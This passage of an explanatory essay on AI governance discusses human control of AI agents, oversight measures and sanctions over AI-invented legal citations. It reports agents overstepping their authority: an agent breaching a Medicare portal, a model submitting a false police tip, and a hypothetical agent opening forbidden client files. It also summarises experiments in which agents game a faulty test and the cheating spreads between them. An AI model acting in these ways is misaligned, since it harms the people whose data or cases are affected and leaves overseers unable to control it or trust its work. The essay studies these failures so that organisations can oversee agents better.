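The intake agent did the job it was given, but badly. Some company documents now include a second kind of failure, in which a system may do something that nobody authorised. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for how its own models behave. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027.

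THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of the company's concerns but not of its models' behavior.

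Suppose the law firm tells its agent to identify the property owner but forbids it to open other clients' files, and the answer is in one of those files. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should leave the question unanswered. If it opened the file anyway, it would correctly identify the city as the owner, and a lawyer who checked the summary for accuracy would find nothing wrong. Reviewing output can't reliably detect unauthorised actions, because such actions can lead to correct answers.

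| | Wrong output | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Intake example | The agent records the wrong owner | The agent opens another client's file |
| Control | A lawyer compares the record with the enquiry | The firm blocks access to other clients' files and logs attempts |
| What the control misses | Actions the agent takes before the comparison | Mistakes the agent makes with information it may use |

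In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the second error model to companies that use AI. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella wants these companies to treat advanced models as insider risks. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes, and that an attacker can compromise it. He doesn't assume that the models are malicious.

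Companies already limit what powerful employees can reach and keep records of what they do. Nadella wants similar controls on models, and he wants them to sit outside the model. His seven principles include these:

- No model should check its own work or be the only thing an important outcome depends on.
- Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter.
- An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.
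- Companies should tell the people affected when a system fails.

Nadella also calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but says it isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. So a company can't rely on the agent's explanation of what it did. Microsoft sells security software and would benefit if companies took this advice, but the argument doesn't depend on who supplies the controls.

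An emergency brake stops the agent's next step but doesn't reverse the last one, and somebody has to notice the problem in time to use it. If the intake agent finishes all 12 steps in a minute, nobody will stop it at step 4. Limits on what the agent can do without approval don't depend on anyone watching.

### Incidents that AI companies have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed several incidents in the months before Nadella's post. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions several hacks and an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. The tip was both a false statement and an action. A person could have stopped it by reading it before it was sent, but once police had it, somebody had to tell them it was false.

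By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

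These incidents support the second error model, since they show that agents sometimes exceed their authority, even at companies that know the technology well. They don't show how often this happens in an ordinary office, because nineteen cases don't give a rate without the number of tasks the agents performed.

The Medicare breach also shows a gap in rules that rely on the user's review. The people whose data an agent might expose have no draft to check and may not know the agent exists. They depend on the company that runs it to detect any breach and tell them, so Nadella's principle on disclosure matters as much as his emergency brake.

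### Agents that check one another

A firm whose agent takes more actions than people can review may use a second agent to check the first. This works best if the two fail independently. When Song had two language models review the same text, some of the same errors seemed hard for both to detect. Agents that share their work can also influence each other.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

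When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in about 0.5% of jobs. If the second cheated 94% of the time after seeing the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat in about 6.6% of jobs, more than 13 times as often. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different experiments, but it shows how much assuming independence can underestimate joint cheating.

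Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record labelled nearly all of those cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there went on to cheat. A firm that measured only the reviewer's catch rate, over 99%, would have missed the effect of the rejected work on other agents.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings worked much less well once a team's record included an accepted cheat, and 82% of agents cheated despite them.

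The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did. A firm would therefore need to test agents together on its own kind of work before relying on a model's good record.

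All the tasks in Vaid's experiments were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments measured rule-breaking, not honest mistakes, so they can't show how often a second intake agent would repeat the error about the library. But a shared record could also lead an agent to repeat an honest mistake. If the second agent reads the file, it will find a private owner, a matching deadline and a consistent calendar entry. It would be more likely to catch the mistake if it started from the woman's message and identified the owner before seeing the first agent's answer.

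## What this means for governing AI systems in use

Somebody has to answer for the errors that get through, whether a person or a second agent checks an AI tool's work. Most workplace policies make the person who used the tool responsible, but that person controls only part of the outcome. The vendor has the most influence over how often the tool makes errors. The employer affects how many of those errors are caught by deciding which tool to buy, who reviews its output and how much time reviewers have.

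Suppose a hospital's AI scribe leaves something important out of 200 notes a year and doctors catch half of these, so 100 remain. If the doctors try harder and catch 60%, 80 remain. If the vendor halves the omissions, or the hospital gives doctors enough time to catch 75%, 50 remain. A policy that only tells doctors to check their notes gives the vendor no reason to improve the scribe and the hospital no reason to give doctors more time.

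### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, and the tank that operators used as a guide stayed full. The operators concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks after learning of a clogged pipe that helped cause the accident.

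Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that stop there. A doctor who signs a note that omits a medication change is in a similar position, because nothing on the page shows the omission. The doctor has more control than the operators had, though, because the doctor heard the patient.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a related argument about official rules. Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned disputed risk assessment tools in the United States. Green looked for the central principle in each and found three approaches:

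- 20 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means
- 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm
- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful"

Green then compared these approaches with research on how people use algorithms. An agency can satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps little if people overrule the algorithm at the wrong times, and Green cites studies in which judges often detained defendants whom the software recommended releasing. The documents that ask for meaningful oversight don't define it. They suggest explaining the algorithm's decisions to reviewers, but experiments have found that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

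Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security and move accountability from vendors and agency leaders to frontline staff. Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

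Green's conclusion is too broad for some office work. Much of the evidence behind it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge can't look up the way a lawyer can look up a case. The argument fits omissions and bias better, since reviewers often have nothing at hand to compare the output with.

Defenders of individual responsibility can reasonably reply that a named person has a reason to be careful, and that a client knows whom to complain about, sue or report to a regulator. Software has no licence to lose, and a large organisation can spread blame so thinly that nobody feels it. A strict rule about who is responsible can even protect junior staff. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware judge calls a lawyer's duty to make reasonable inquiries before filing "nondelegable" (Will, 2026), so the lawyer who signs can't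 pass it to a paralegal, who would otherwise be easy to blame.

Penalties deter errors only if people can find the errors and expect someone to notice the ones they miss. Suppose a lawyer on a flat fee would need five hours, worth $2,500, to read all the cases in a brief. If courts discover one misdescribed case in ten and the fine is $2,500, the expected fine for a brief with one such case is $250. Damage to the lawyer's reputation probably matters more than the fine, but it also happens only if somebody notices the error.

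### The lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee

Will's order concerns the AI subcommittee chair mentioned earlier, whose correction kept the false descriptions of the cases. The chair was a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm in Wilmington. Brinsa reports that the chair drafted and shortened arguments with Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He was leading the firm's pilot of the tool, which the firm had not yet approved for everyone. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

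Opposing lawyers exposed the errors within five days. Will gives an example of an error that remained after the correction. The brief cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people who run companies almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with those companies. That principle doesn't appear in the decision, which is about using company money for personal benefit.

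Under the court's Rule 11, a law firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances". In July 2026, Will ordered the firm to describe its written AI policies, how it had communicated them, and the procedures, training and technical safeguards it had or planned. According to Brinsa, the firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to check that AI output was accurate and complete, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees before he filed the brief.

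In November, Will accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and did not penalize the firm. The lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself. Will didn't require an AI ethics course, because the lawyer had already taken several and helped lead the firm's training.

He is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he chose the tool, had the authority to insist on a proper check and could have read the cases. His first letter to the court attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review, so the paralegal came closer to being one. The judge in a Kansas patent case recognised the problem. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly reports that the most junior lawyer was admonished but not fined, because his supervisors had neither expected nor told him to check the substance of the filing.

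The Delaware ruling gives firms a reason to write policies and train staff, and it is reasonable to treat a firm that did both differently from one that did neither. But Will didn't ask the firm how many errors its checks catch. A court can inspect a policy and a training record more easily than it can tell whether partners have time to read the cases they cite, so a firm that mainly wants to limit its liability will spend first on policies and training.

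If firms were liable for every violation regardless of their safeguards, they would have a reason to adopt whatever measures reduced errors most, including ones no court would examine. A careful firm would then sometimes be liable for a partner who ignored its rules, though less often than a careless firm. One compromise would keep the exception but require the firm to prove that its safeguards work, for example with the results of spot checks on earlier filings.

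Other courts have given firms credit for policies, even late ones. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that a bankruptcy judge in Alabama reprimanded a lawyer but did not sanction the firm, Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani. In an opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge credited the firm with paying over $55,000 in other parties' legal fees, adopting a cite-checking policy and giving its lawyers more training. The firm did all of this after the court demanded an explanation. In Oregon, Buchalter escaped sanctions after one of its lawyers took responsibility and the firm promised to educate its staff, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*.

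Firms can't count on this treatment, though. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that an Illinois judge ordered the firm Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed the motion to pay $10,000. In June 2026, a New York appeal court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (Mealey's, 2026).

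Supervisors can be liable too. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes a California lawyer who had to pay $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who filed invented citations. It calls such a penalty rare. In a firm where partners set the deadlines, it makes more sense to fine the supervisor than the person who prompted the AI.

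### What vendors' terms leave to the customer

Vendors' contracts make the customer responsible for errors before any workplace policy assigns that responsibility to staff. OpenAI's terms of use dated December 2024 warn that output may be inaccurate and require users to evaluate it before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate.

Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in 2025, make the business customer responsible for deciding whether output suits the customer's purpose and whether it needs human review. The customer must also tell its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. An employer may put this warning in its staff policy only because its contract requires it, which is another reason not to read a verification clause as the employer's own view of how AI fails.

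Both companies limit their liability, in most cases to about what the customer paid over the previous year. For a $30 monthly subscription that is $360, which would cover little of the refund a client might be owed for a report with invented sources. But both promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over output, so vendors can evidently accept some liability for what their models write, even though they have accepted little for its accuracy.

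Vendors have a reasonable defence for not accepting liability for a general chatbot's mistakes. They don't know whether a customer wants help with a birthday speech or a drug dose, and a low subscription price can't cover the cost of every possible mistake. The defence is weaker for a product built for one job. A company that sells an AI scribe knows that doctors will use it for clinical notes and can measure how often it omits a medication. A hospital buying one could ask for a contractual limit on omissions and an agreed way of counting them.

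### What the law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the company that builds a high-risk AI system and the deployer that uses it. The builder must declare how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

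"Support" could include time to check outputs, which most workplace policies leave out. But the Act doesn't require deployers to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch. Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because the research Green cites found that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the deadlines for the Act's rules on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027, as the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes software for recruiting and evaluating workers, so an employer that ranks job applicants with AI has about another year to prepare. Using AI to produce a market report or contract summary will normally fall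 outside the high-risk rules.

The Act's provision on AI literacy covers much more office work. In its original form, which has applied since February 2025, it requires deployers of any AI system to take steps to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough for their work. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists AI literacy among the provisions that the amendments change, so employers can't rely on summaries from before July 2026. Staff can at least learn from training that a real citation may not support the claim it is cited for. But in the randomised trial described earlier, training didn't fully protect doctors from planted errors.

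American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, deal with a different danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. In California, these include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Neither law requires a law firm to report citing invented cases in a filing, or a hospital to report finding 500 incomplete notes.

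### Measures an employer could take

Green would replace trust in human oversight with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency used the algorithm. A private employer is unlikely to seek public approval for a chatbot, but it can collect evidence that people can oversee it.

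The evidence best supports retesting a tool after each model update. Liu and colleagues found that the model behind free ChatGPT invented far more case citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024. At those rates, a test of 300 citations would find about four invented cases before the change and about 20 after it, so a firm would almost certainly notice the increase. Looking up 300 cases takes about five hours at a minute each. Because vendors don't always announce updates, the firm should also repeat the test on fixed dates and ask for a contract term that requires notice of updates.

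Published error rates for each task would help employers choose tools and decide how much of the output to check. The main difficulty is agreeing on what counts as an error. The audit of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues gave very different results under different standards, so a vendor could truthfully report a low rate by choosing a lenient standard. The rates would be much more useful if an independent body applied one standard to every product and reported omissions separately.

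Publishing a misleadingly low failure rate could be worse than publishing none, because it may persuade reviewers to skip checks, as one did with the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment. Nobody has shown that people would react as strongly. Even so, an employer that publishes a rate should also say which model version and task it applies to, and withdraw it after the model is updated.

Employers have reason to budget time for checking mainly because checking takes time that an instruction to be careful doesn't provide. A doctor, for example, may need 50 minutes to review a day's notes. The experiments described earlier don't establish how many more errors people catch with each extra minute. But setting the time aside would certainly make the employer count it against the time the tool saves. If checking takes as much time as the tool saves, the employer will see that in its own schedule, and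 staff won't have to choose between missing a deadline and skipping a check.

Setting the level of review by cost and harm makes better use of reviewers' time. This seems to have helped the Portuguese programme for home improvements, but there each item could be checked against a definite answer in another document. Most reports and advice have no such answers, so an employer would do better to list specific kinds of work than to let staff judge which documents are "important". It can require a check that every claim is supported in anything that goes to a court or supports an investment, and check only a sample of internal meeting summaries. For agents, the employer should also consider whether anyone can undo the action.

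Planting known errors would tell an employer its catch rate, which none of the policies discussed earlier ask for. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If reviewers find a share c of the planted errors and also find k real ones, the documents originally contained roughly

real errors ≈ k / c

Suppose a firm plants 50 errors in a batch of drafts. Its reviewers find 30 of them, or 60%, and also find 12 real errors. At that catch rate, the drafts probably contained about 20 real errors, of which about eight remain. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% margin on the catch rate is about 14 percentage points either way, so the estimate of real errors could reasonably range from 16 to 26.

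The formula assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A firm that plants only fake case names won't learn whether its reviewers catch misgrounding, and it has to delete true statements from some drafts to learn whether they catch omissions. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the evidence for this comes from studies of visual search and may not carry over to text. The firm needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before a document leaves the firm. Hospitals should plant errors only in copies of notes, because a false dose in a real record is too dangerous.

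Aviation offers a model for learning from the errors that people do catch. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses. NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation, removes names before sharing the lessons. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person responsible reports them within ten days. Structural engineers have a similar scheme, CROSS, whose reports have exposed flaws in design software that individual firms might have treated as isolated mistakes.

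Workplaces have plenty of errors to report to such a scheme, since most regular AI users in the Romanian hospital survey had come across an AI error that could have affected a patient's care. Under the template by O'Keefe and colleagues, a report starts an investigation, which may discourage a nurse who was using ChatGPT without permission from reporting an error. A scheme run by a professional body could promise not to pass names to employers.

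A confidential reporting scheme can't keep every error private, because a lawyer who discovers a false citation after filing has to correct it with the court. Voluntary reports also can't provide an error rate, since nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. But they can reveal kinds of error that never reach a court database, such as an omission that a doctor noticed just before signing a note. A hospital could then plant similar omissions in copies of its notes to find out how often its doctors catch them.
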